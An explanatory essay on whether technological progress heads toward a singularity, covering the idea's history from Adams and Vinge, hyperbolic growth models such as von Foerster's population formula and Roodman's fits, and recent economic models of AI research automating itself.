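# Whether technological progress leads to a singularity or through changing paradigms shaped by people and AI

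## What the two views claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that human affairs as we know them cannot continue, and nobody can predict what comes after. Most people who expect it think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, because machines that help design better machines would make each round of improvement shorter than the last. Other theorists expect no singularity. They think technology moves through a series of paradigms, which are shared ways of working that last for a time and are then replaced, and that people and AI systems together determine which one comes next.

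For decades this was mostly an argument among futurists, but in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies took it up. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also reported more guarded statements from Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, who put us in the "foothills" of the singularity, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and preferred the term "the AI exponential". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. He thought it evident that we are in the early stages of the singularity (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*).

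Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney had already replied to Altman in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). A language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends, so they argued that such a model cannot make itself smarter. Improving it takes another training run with new data that people have curated. Even when a model helps to improve its own surroundings, it does so inside a loop that people started.

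The two sides disagree less about the facts than one might expect. Axios also reported that humans still select the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a "singularity". Axios used the word for the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders use it more loosely, to mean that AI now drives change faster than humans can keep up. Riemer and Peter require machine intelligence that exceeds ours and repeatedly improves itself. They object that a model's parameters are fixed, but that test is too narrow, since a model that never alters itself could still design its successor. Their better objection is that humans initiate the loop of improvement, though its strength depends on how much of that work people continue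 to do.

### Coal, a conversation and four routes

The idea is older than the computer. Henry Adams, an American historian, measured progress by world coal output, which had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) applied the same ratio to ocean steamers. A passenger crossing the Atlantic in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He wanted a steeper rate for the movement of thought and chose a law of squares, though he admitted that any other formula would do as well.

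In a 1909 essay, the last in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams used the law to calculate dates. In his scheme, the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. A religious phase of 90,000 years is followed by a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. Next come an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase of about four, which brings thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasts another century, thought reaches that limit in about 2025.

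That last date, uncanny as it looks now, depends on measuring time in years. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the same law applied to months gives the electric phase five years instead of seventeen. Adams did not rely on the figures and left it to physicists to assign proper values. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, presents Adams as a forerunner who expected a "straight line to infinity" by 2025. But Adams did not commit to runaway acceleration. In the 1909 essay, Adams also allowed for an indefinitely long stationary period, and in the 1904 chapter, Adams allowed that the mind might behave like a plant and reach its limits of growth.

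The word "singularity" came later, in Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of life. Together these gave the appearance of a coming "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is one sentence of Ulam's paraphrase, and it describes only an appearance and doesn't mention thinking machines, though later writers treat it as von Neumann's forecast. In the sentence just before it, which Ulam put in quotation marks, von Neumann worried about a different possibility, that humanity's interests might change, that present curiosities in science might cease, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind".

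Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made superhuman intelligence the centre of the idea. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four ways to get it:

- computers that "wake up" with more than human intelligence;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using one counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

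Vinge expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what ifs" in their heads. Minds that run those simulations faster still would speed up progress again, including progress in making still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". The statistician I. J. Good had argued for such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

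Vinge also claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that each step in automation brings such a great advantage in trade, war or even art that a country which forbids the step merely ensures that someone else takes it first. This is a serious argument about restraint, but it only explains why somebody will build whatever gives an advantage. It doesn't show that superhuman intelligence is feasible, and Vinge knew this. In the failure the essay describes, engineers prove unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance levels off, and we get some very powerful machines that never wake up. Vinge thought such a world would seem a golden age but would also be an end of progress.

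### Four shapes of growth

Much of the question depends on the shape of the growth curve, and four shapes come up often. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the doubling time stays constant, as with Adams's coal. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first, is steepest about halfway up, and levels off under a ceiling. In the table, every quantity starts at 1, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

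| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 9 | 16 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 11 | 32 | no finite value | 7.8 |

The faster-than-exponential column is 10 divided by the years remaining until year 10. Its first doubling takes five years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the decade. The column has the smallest number in each row up to year 8, but it reaches 10 at year 9 and 100 a little over a month before the end of the decade. Some curves grow faster than an exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Adams's squares (6, 36, 1,296), for example, grow faster and faster, but each is a finite number.

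The shapes are hard to tell apart from early data. In year 2 the exponential and the S-curve differ by a tenth, which is less than the error in most measures of technological progress. Someone who has seen only the first few rows cannot predict the last one from them, and has to argue from the mechanism that produces the growth.

### Three meanings of "converge"

The claim that progress "converges" on a singularity can mean three different things. One is that some quantity grows to infinity by a definite date, as in the table. (A mathematician would say that the quantity diverges, while the dates of its ever closer doublings converge.) This is called a finite-time singularity, and one can test for it, at least in principle, by fitting curves.

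Convergence can also mean that different paths end in the same place. Hot coffee and iced water left in one room both reach room temperature, and they change more slowly as they approach it, so this kind of convergence doesn't require acceleration. Vinge's claim that four routes lead to the singularity is of this kind. Having four routes makes it more likely that at least one is open, but less so than if they were independent, because the first three all depend largely on better computer hardware. The routes may not all lead to the same outcome, however. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, concluded that "singularity" covers two very different scenarios. In one, software minds surpass us and may threaten our existence. In the other, our descendants become superintelligent by merging with their technology. These remain different outcomes even though Vinge,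 who at first hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the clearly safer route, ended up unsure that it was.

In the remaining sense, a singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Eden traces the term to this sense and to black holes, where nobody outside can observe what happens past the event horizon. Prediction can fail without any quantity becoming infinite. Weather forecasts lose their value after a couple of weeks although the weather is not speeding up, and steady exponential growth could become too fast for any legislature to keep up with. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, doubts that there will be any such line to cross. Intelligence has many dimensions, and progress on them is uneven, so he does not expect our descendants to identify a single moment when the singularity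 happened.

The idea of a horizon past which all our models fail is also hard to reconcile with a fixed destination, because no model would be left to show that every path past the horizon ends the same way. The consistent claim is the more modest one that many routes lead to superhuman intelligence and that what it leads to is unknown.

### Paradigms, and who chooses the next one

The rival view takes the term "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm consists of the methods, standards, and model achievements that a scientific community shares. Model achievements, such as Newton's *Principia*, show what a good solution looks like. Scientists normally solve puzzles within the paradigm. As they find more results that do not fit, they lose confidence in it and propose alternatives, and eventually a new paradigm replaces it and redefines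 which problems count. Kuhn thought later paradigms were better than earlier ones, but he compared the process to Darwinian evolution, which has no set goal. He wrote about natural science, but others have since applied the idea to technology. A familiar example is the shift in AI from hand-coded knowledge to learning from data.

The idea of a singularity is compatible with changing paradigms. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularity theorist after Vinge, also describes technologies replacing one another, each following an S-curve, and holds that the succession as a whole grows exponentially. The rival view claims that the technology alone does not determine the direction of progress, because people decide which problems to fund, which products to buy and what to forbid. The resulting systems change what people can do and eventually what they want, which shapes their next choices.

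Present evidence gives some support to the view that people and AI steer progress jointly. Riemer and Peter observe that AI systems act on goals people give them, whereas human goals arise from the need to eat, sleep and belong. But this only describes where goals come from today. Vinge argues that competition will make human choices matter less and less, because whoever declines a profitable step loses to someone who takes it. A defender of joint steering has to show that human choices still make a difference under that pressure, not just that people currently set the goals.

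### Three questions to keep apart

Fisher and Severini sort the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. They also distinguish a strong form of transformationalism, which holds that this change is inevitable, from a weak form, which holds that it is only probable. The division is useful, but it does not separate three questions that can be answered independently: whether progress keeps accelerating, whether different routes lead to the same outcome, and whether humans continue to shape the path.

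Three yes-or-no questions allow eight sets of answers, all of them coherent. A fixed end can be paired with continuing human influence, though this is the least obvious pairing. Travellers choosing between roads to the same town still decide their route and when they arrive. The singularity view usually answers yes, yes and no, while the changing-paradigms view usually answers no, no and yes.

Many people hold other positions. Kurzweil expects acceleration and treats the singularity as humanity's destiny, but thinks humans will be part of it. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil describes intelligent machines as a way of "us expanding who we are". The third answer could be disputed, because people can be part of a process without steering it. Clark thinks the singularity has begun and that humanity can share in the benefits if it exercises foresight and restraint.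 This view accepts acceleration but leaves the outcome open. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but sees no reason to consider superintelligence more important than earlier rises in complexity.

Vinge argues that if the singularity can happen, it will, but he also leaves room for human influence. In the same essay, he compares the singularity to an avalanche that nobody can stop once it moves, but he adds that small things trigger it and that we have the freedom to set the initial conditions. On this view, progress accelerates and people lose control of it, but the outcome may still depend on what they did beforehand.

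## Growth laws that reach infinity at a fixed date

The finite-time singularity is the only version of the singularity idea that comes with an equation, which scholars have been fitting to human history since 1960. One of the dates they obtained was 13 November 2026, which passed without a singularity. The equation still matters because most arguments for runaway growth rely on the same mathematics.

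Let x be the size of something that grows, such as a population or an economy, and let

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e).

The left-hand side is the amount that x gains per year. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^e. Here k sets the general pace, and the exponent e (not the base of natural logarithms) is what economists call an elasticity. If x rises by 1 per cent, its growth rate changes by about e per cent.

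To solve the equation, move everything containing x to one side, which gives x^(−1−e) dx = k dt, and integrate from a starting value x₀ at time zero. Unless e is zero, the result is

x = (x₀^(−e) − e·k·t)^(−1/e).

When e is positive, the bracket shrinks at a constant rate, and x becomes infinite at the moment the bracket reaches zero:

t* = 1/(e·k·x₀^e).

When e is zero, the growth rate is always k, so x grows exponentially and is finite at every date. When e is negative, the bracket grows, so x rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At e = −1, growth is linear. The table starts from x₀ = 1 with k = 0.03, so x initially grows at 3 per cent a year.

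| e | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | x becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 years | 8.3 years | 4.2 years | in year 33.3 |
| 0 | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | never |
| −0.5 | 27.6 years | 39.1 years | 55.2 years | never |

Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before it. For any positive e, however small, this factor is below one and x reaches infinity at a finite date. With e = 0.1, the first doubling takes 22.3 years, in practice indistinguishable from the exponential's 23.1, but x still reaches infinity in year 333. The date also depends heavily on k. At e = 1, lowering k from 3 to 2 per cent a year moves the date from year 33 to year 50.

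Like Adams's squares, some growth models speed up forever without reaching infinity at a fixed date. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that one example is the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model, in which growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Showing that growth speeds up is therefore not enough to show that it reaches infinity at a fixed date, because it must also speed up steeply enough.

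### The population curve of 1960

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population in *Science*. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down, which gives an S-curve. Von Foerster's group thought humans might be an exception. People communicate, so a larger population can form larger coalitions against hunger and disease, and its growth rate may rise with its numbers. They fitted this assumption to 24 estimates covering about two thousand years and obtained

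N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. This corresponds to an e of about 1.01, almost the first row of the table. At any moment, the population should double in roughly half the time that remains. The formula missed the estimates by only about 7 per cent on average, measured as a root mean square.

The day of the month was a joke, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as the population biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). The prediction's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his coauthors first settled on the date informally and then fitted the rest of the curve to it.

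For three decades, population matched or exceeded the curve. The world passed five billion people in July 1987, according to BRF's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, when the formula gave 4.7 billion. Population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, as the mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. It then fell behind the formula, a change that Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also places in the 1990s. By mid-2024 the formula gave 76 billion, while the actual population was 8.2 billion, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024).

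The growth rate fell below the formula's well before total population did. The formula gives an annual rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which is 1.7 per cent in 1968, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3 per cent in 1993. The actual rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper. So in 1968 population was growing faster than the formula predicted, and it built up a lead. From about 1980 the formula predicted a rate that the world has never reached, but the lead took more than a decade to disappear, so the total still showed no shortfall in 1987.

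The acceleration ended because women had fewer children, not because of famine or crowding. Women had over five children each in the 1960s and have 2.3 now, according to bne IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is fair to the formula but less fair to the paper, which ended by recommending a birth rate about half that of 1960. The world's birth rate has roughly halved since 1960. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster and his co-authors were writing about self-regulation and never believed in the date. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and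 the Housewife*, agrees that self-regulation was central but finds the paper unclear about whether it meant birth control or coercion.

A little over eight billion people were alive when the date arrived. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

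The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, regard an infinity in an equation as a sign that some abrupt change of regime is coming. They were right about population, but the change was a slowdown. An infinity in a fitted curve shows that the curve must stop describing growth at some point, but not whether growth will then be faster or slower than before.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

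Von Foerster's group had only a loose argument about coalitions. The economist Michael Kremer gave a tighter one in 1993, building on Lee. His first premise is that any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough or a field. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful discovery, a larger population makes more discoveries, and everyone can use them all. His second premise, from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history, when better methods raised output, more children survived, until income per head was back near subsistence. Population growth therefore led to more ideas, which increased the food supply and allowed the population to grow further.

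Suppose that land is fixed and that output is A·N^a, where A is the level of technology, N is the population, and a is below one because each extra worker on the same land adds less. Income per head is then A·N^(a−1). If income per head stays at subsistence, a 1 per cent improvement in A supports 1/(1−a) per cent more people. If the growth rate of A is also proportional to N, then so is the growth rate of N, which means e = 1. These assumptions about ideas and food produce very nearly von Foerster's curve.

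The model can still reach infinity at a fixed date if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Suppose that each 1 per cent rise in A lowers A's growth rate, for a given population, by b per cent. The same steps then give e = 1 − b·(1−a). With a at one half and b at one, e falls from 1 to 0.5, which delays the singularity but does not prevent it. Diminishing returns to research prevent a singularity in this model only if they are steep enough to push e down to zero.

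Kremer compared population with its growth rate over a million years and found that the model fit the data well until a couple of centuries ago. After that, rising incomes no longer led to more children, and Kremer adjusted the model to account for this. A comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* treats the breakdown as unremarkable, since models of early growth usually stop working at some point.

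Roodman extends the loop from people to the whole economy and illustrates it with a toy example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and education creates a second copy of the economy, which doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment also quadruples, so each input grows from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36. After one more round, output is 1,764.

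Textbook models avoid this explosion. Robert Solow's model from the 1950s settles into steady growth because it takes the growth rates of technology and labour as given. Roodman objects that such models produce steady growth only because economists build it in. But the toy example also makes a convenient assumption, that more output leads to more of every input, including workers. Since the demographic transition, more output has no longer led to more workers.

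### One curve or a few jumps

In the year von Foerster's paper appeared, Edward Deevey plotted population over a much longer period as a succession of waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned this picture into a model of world product, the value of everything the world produces, since two million BC. In Hanson's account, growth is exponential most of the time. Very rarely, a faster way of growing appears inside the old economy, too small at first to notice, and keeps growing at its faster rate until it dominates.

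Hanson tried two versions, one that simply adds the exponentials together and one that also estimates how gradually each mode gives way to the next. These are the times that world product takes to double in each mode:

| Growth mode | Simple sum | With adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unidentified | 58 years | none |
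| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8 per cent on average, while the best single hyperbola missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favours the exponentials, because four of them have eight adjustable numbers, a level and a doubling time for each, while a hyperbola has three, and Hanson had 54 data points. With only three exponentials the fit was visibly much worse, and Hanson could not say what the mode with the 58-year doubling time was. The version with adjustable transitions, which Hanson prefers, avoids that problem, but in it industry only begins to dominate around 2020 and should eventually double world product every 6.3 years. According to Roodman's figures, the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

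In Hanson's preferred version, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and if the pattern holds, the next will double world product about every two weeks. This estimate rests on three past ratios, one of which compares hunting with the growth of animal brains, which is not an economy. The same method gives 1976 or 1996 for the arrival of the next mode, both already past when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. In this model, growth would reach infinity at a fixed date only through an endless series of ever faster modes, by the same arithmetic as the shrinking doublings, and Hanson considered such a series unreasonable.

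Roodman instead kept the single law and added chance to it. In this stochastic model, growth depends on the size of the economy, as in the equation above. The model also includes a constant term for depreciation and a random shock at every instant. Shocks have lasting effects because an early invention brings forward everything that builds on it. Roodman fitted the model to world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and then simulated other histories from the same starting point. In one of the first twenty, output exploded before 3000 BCE, and in some it still had not by 5000 CE.

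The estimate of e is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the previous one. With world product in 2019 as the starting point, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way. The estimated probability of never exploding is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than almost certain.

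That absurd confidence is justified only if the model has the right form, and Roodman's own test suggests that it does not. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to a given date, simulated many continuations, and found the percentile at which the next real observation fell. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above the 90th, and the four since 1990 are all low. Growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier trend, as Hanson's picture implies, and recent growth has been slower than the law requires. World product would have to double between 2019 and about 2028 for a smooth curve with this e to reach infinity in 2047. That would take growth of about 8 per cent a year, more than twice the average for 2000 to 2019.

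The doubling times show the recent slowdown. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists them from the year 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, the next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. Under any law with a constant positive e, each doubling should take less time than the one before.

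Some economists doubt that productivity grows even exponentially. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, which corresponds to e = −1. For the distant past, Philippon's model suggests linear growth that became steeper at rare moments, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also follow the additive pattern. Productivity is only one part of world output, so this does not refute Roodman's fit, but it suggests that the long acceleration came in a few bursts.

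A few jumps in the growth rate describe the last three centuries of economic growth better than one smooth hyperbola does. This doesn't make another acceleration unlikely, since growth has jumped before, but nobody can predict its date from the curve between jumps.

### What the ancient numbers can support

All these fits rely on figures for periods when nobody counted. The demographers Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many of these studies use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman's series starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and has no other data point until 5000 BCE. Von Foerster's formula, extended back to 10,000 BCE, gives about 16 million.

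World product is not an independent check on population either. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies those 4 million people by 400 dollars a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above that level until about 1800, so for most of its length the series is roughly population multiplied by a constant. Fitting the same kind of curve to both series therefore adds little evidence beyond the fit to population.

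Errors are also hard to see in the usual graphs. World product doubled between fifteen and sixteen times from 10,000 BCE to 2019, so on a logarithmic scale an error of a factor of two moves a point by about a fifteenth of the graph's height. The horizontal axis typically shows the logarithm of the years remaining until a date near 2050 that the analyst chooses. Hanson used 2050 and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. He also plotted growth rates against the size of the economy, which requires no such date, and that graph looks much noisier.

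Doubling times fell from many centuries to a couple of decades, and no plausible revision of the ancient figures would reverse that acceleration. But the figures are not precise enough to determine the value of e or whether growth followed a curve or a series of steps.

### Could AI restore the loop?

Human reproduction will probably not restart the old loop. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think humanity is now likely below replacement fertility, the number of births that keeps a population constant. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) shows that fertility has not recovered in places where it has fallen to a low level.

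Some theorists expect machines to take over the role that population growth once played. Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity and that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers. Alexander calls the argument very speculative and, in the SSC Podcast (2019) version, credits most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. In Kremer's terms, richer people stopped having more children, but a richer economy can buy more computers to run more copies of an AI system. A new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas copying a trained system takes only as long as supplying the hardware. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion.

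This is a good reply to the claim that the demographic transition permanently rules out a singularity, but it works only if machines can replace researchers almost completely. If some essential part of the work still needs people, the loop cannot speed up the growth of that human labour, which can then hold the whole system to steady growth, as in Solow's model. Physical inputs also matter. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. Delays in the spread of new technology matter less, because they rule out a literal infinity but still permit enormous growth.

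Even if AI closes the loop, the date of 2047 would not apply, because Roodman estimated k and e from twelve thousand years in which all ideas came from people and each new researcher had to grow up first. A loop that runs through machines would have its own values of k and e, which can only be estimated by measuring AI research.

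## When AI that improves AI speeds itself up

The classic argument that machines could take over the loop is about sixty years old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
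4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Line 3 is reasonable. If people built the first such machine, and it designs better than they do, it can presumably design something better than itself. But line 4 does not follow from line 3. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the improvement is 10 per cent the first time, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, halving at every step. The improvements never end, but no machine is more than about 21 per cent better than the original. Line 3 also does not limit how long each design may take.

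*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can then produce a successor 10 per cent more intelligent again, and fifty such generations multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. If every generation takes the same time, this growth is only exponential. For growth to be faster than exponential, the percentage gains have to increase or the generations have to get shorter.

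Doubling times would shorten if the designers ran on the computers they were improving. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described this "speed explosion" in 1985. If computing speed doubles after two years of work, and the workers speed up with it, the next doubling takes one year, and speed follows von Foerster's growth law to infinity within four years. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity. The argument assumes that later doublings take no more work than the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that improvement cycles probably cannot keep shortening forever. Some take months, while designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. If the cycle time reaches a minimum, growth can fall back from faster-than-exponential to exponential.

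### Two loops and one condition

Whether the gains shrink faster than the work speeds up is a question about quantities, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduce it to a sum. They start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less training computation it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. (Matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019.) In the Jones model, A improves at the rate

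dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is usually below one, because added researchers may duplicate one another's efforts or struggle to split up the most valuable work, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. The number β measures how much harder ideas become to find, as b did in the population model. If β is 0.6, a 1 per cent rise in A lifts yearly progress by only 0.4 per cent. With a fixed number of researchers, progress accelerates only if the exponent 1−β exceeds one, which means that each discovery makes the next ones much easier. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found it well below one, and steady progress has required ever more research.

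Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability, C, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training computation. More capable systems help human researchers find the next improvement, so efficiency now affects its own progress both directly and through capability. The strength of the route through capability is the product of its two elasticities. With outside inputs fixed, efficiency accelerates if

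(direct effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of C on dA/dt) × (effect of A on C) > 1,

where each effect is an elasticity. The sum plays the part of 1 + e in the earlier growth law, which is why the threshold is one.

In an example with invented numbers, the direct effect is 0.4 and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent. If a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of progress by 0.8 per cent, the sum is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, and the acceleration dies out. If it raises the rate of progress by 1.4 per cent, the sum is 0.4 + (1.4 × 0.5) = 1.1, and the acceleration sustains itself. The table is based on the assumptions that efficiency is tripling each year when the numbers of researchers and chips stop growing, and that the elasticities never change.

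| Sum | First doubling of efficiency | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.1 months | 32 months | 13.7 years |
| 1.0 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 months | 3.7 months | 4.6 years |

The first doublings look almost alike whether the sum is 0.8 or 1.1, as with the earlier growth curves. At 0.8, progress slows but never stops, while at 1.1, efficiency would reach infinity after about nine years if nothing weakened the loop.

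In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists say they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. Their condition also shows that full automation is not what matters most, since a laboratory could automate all of its research and the sum could still be below one.

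Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine full automation on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling efficiency doubles the research those chips can do, the sum becomes (1−β) + λ, which exceeds one when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson compared the past speed of software progress with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that the return is probably above one.

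That result deserves limited weight because its measure of research effort counts only people. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and the calculation attributes its contribution to the researchers. Davidson's follow-up with Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relies heavily on the same earlier estimates, so it adds little independent support on this point.

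### What could break the loop

The elasticities will not stay constant if some input becomes a bottleneck. Human judgement is an obvious candidate, but the evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI systems doing research were weak in both taste and execution. Models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the models often fail at complex debugging.

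The loop can accelerate even if people remain part of research, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a range of tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, some of which only humans can do. As the human-only share shrinks, researchers concentrate on what remains. In the paper's calibration, halving that share raises the maximum output of the whole process almost sixfold. The share never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate without end if the share shrinks fast enough. A fixed share would hold the loop to the pace of the people in it. Each chip must also do more and more research, because otherwise automation only spreads the same chips over more tasks.

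Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory doubled its researchers but not its chips, they might design smaller and cleverer experiments, or they might spend more time waiting for the machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which by estimating the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above one, abundant AI labour can make up for scarce chips. If it is below one, the supply of chips caps research effort, and a software-only explosion would require each discovery to speed up later ones so strongly that human researchers alone could set it off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

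They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When the input is raw computing power, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour and chips substitute easily for each other. But the largest models were growing, so a test run near their scale needed more and more computing power. When the input is instead the number of these near-frontier experiments, the estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

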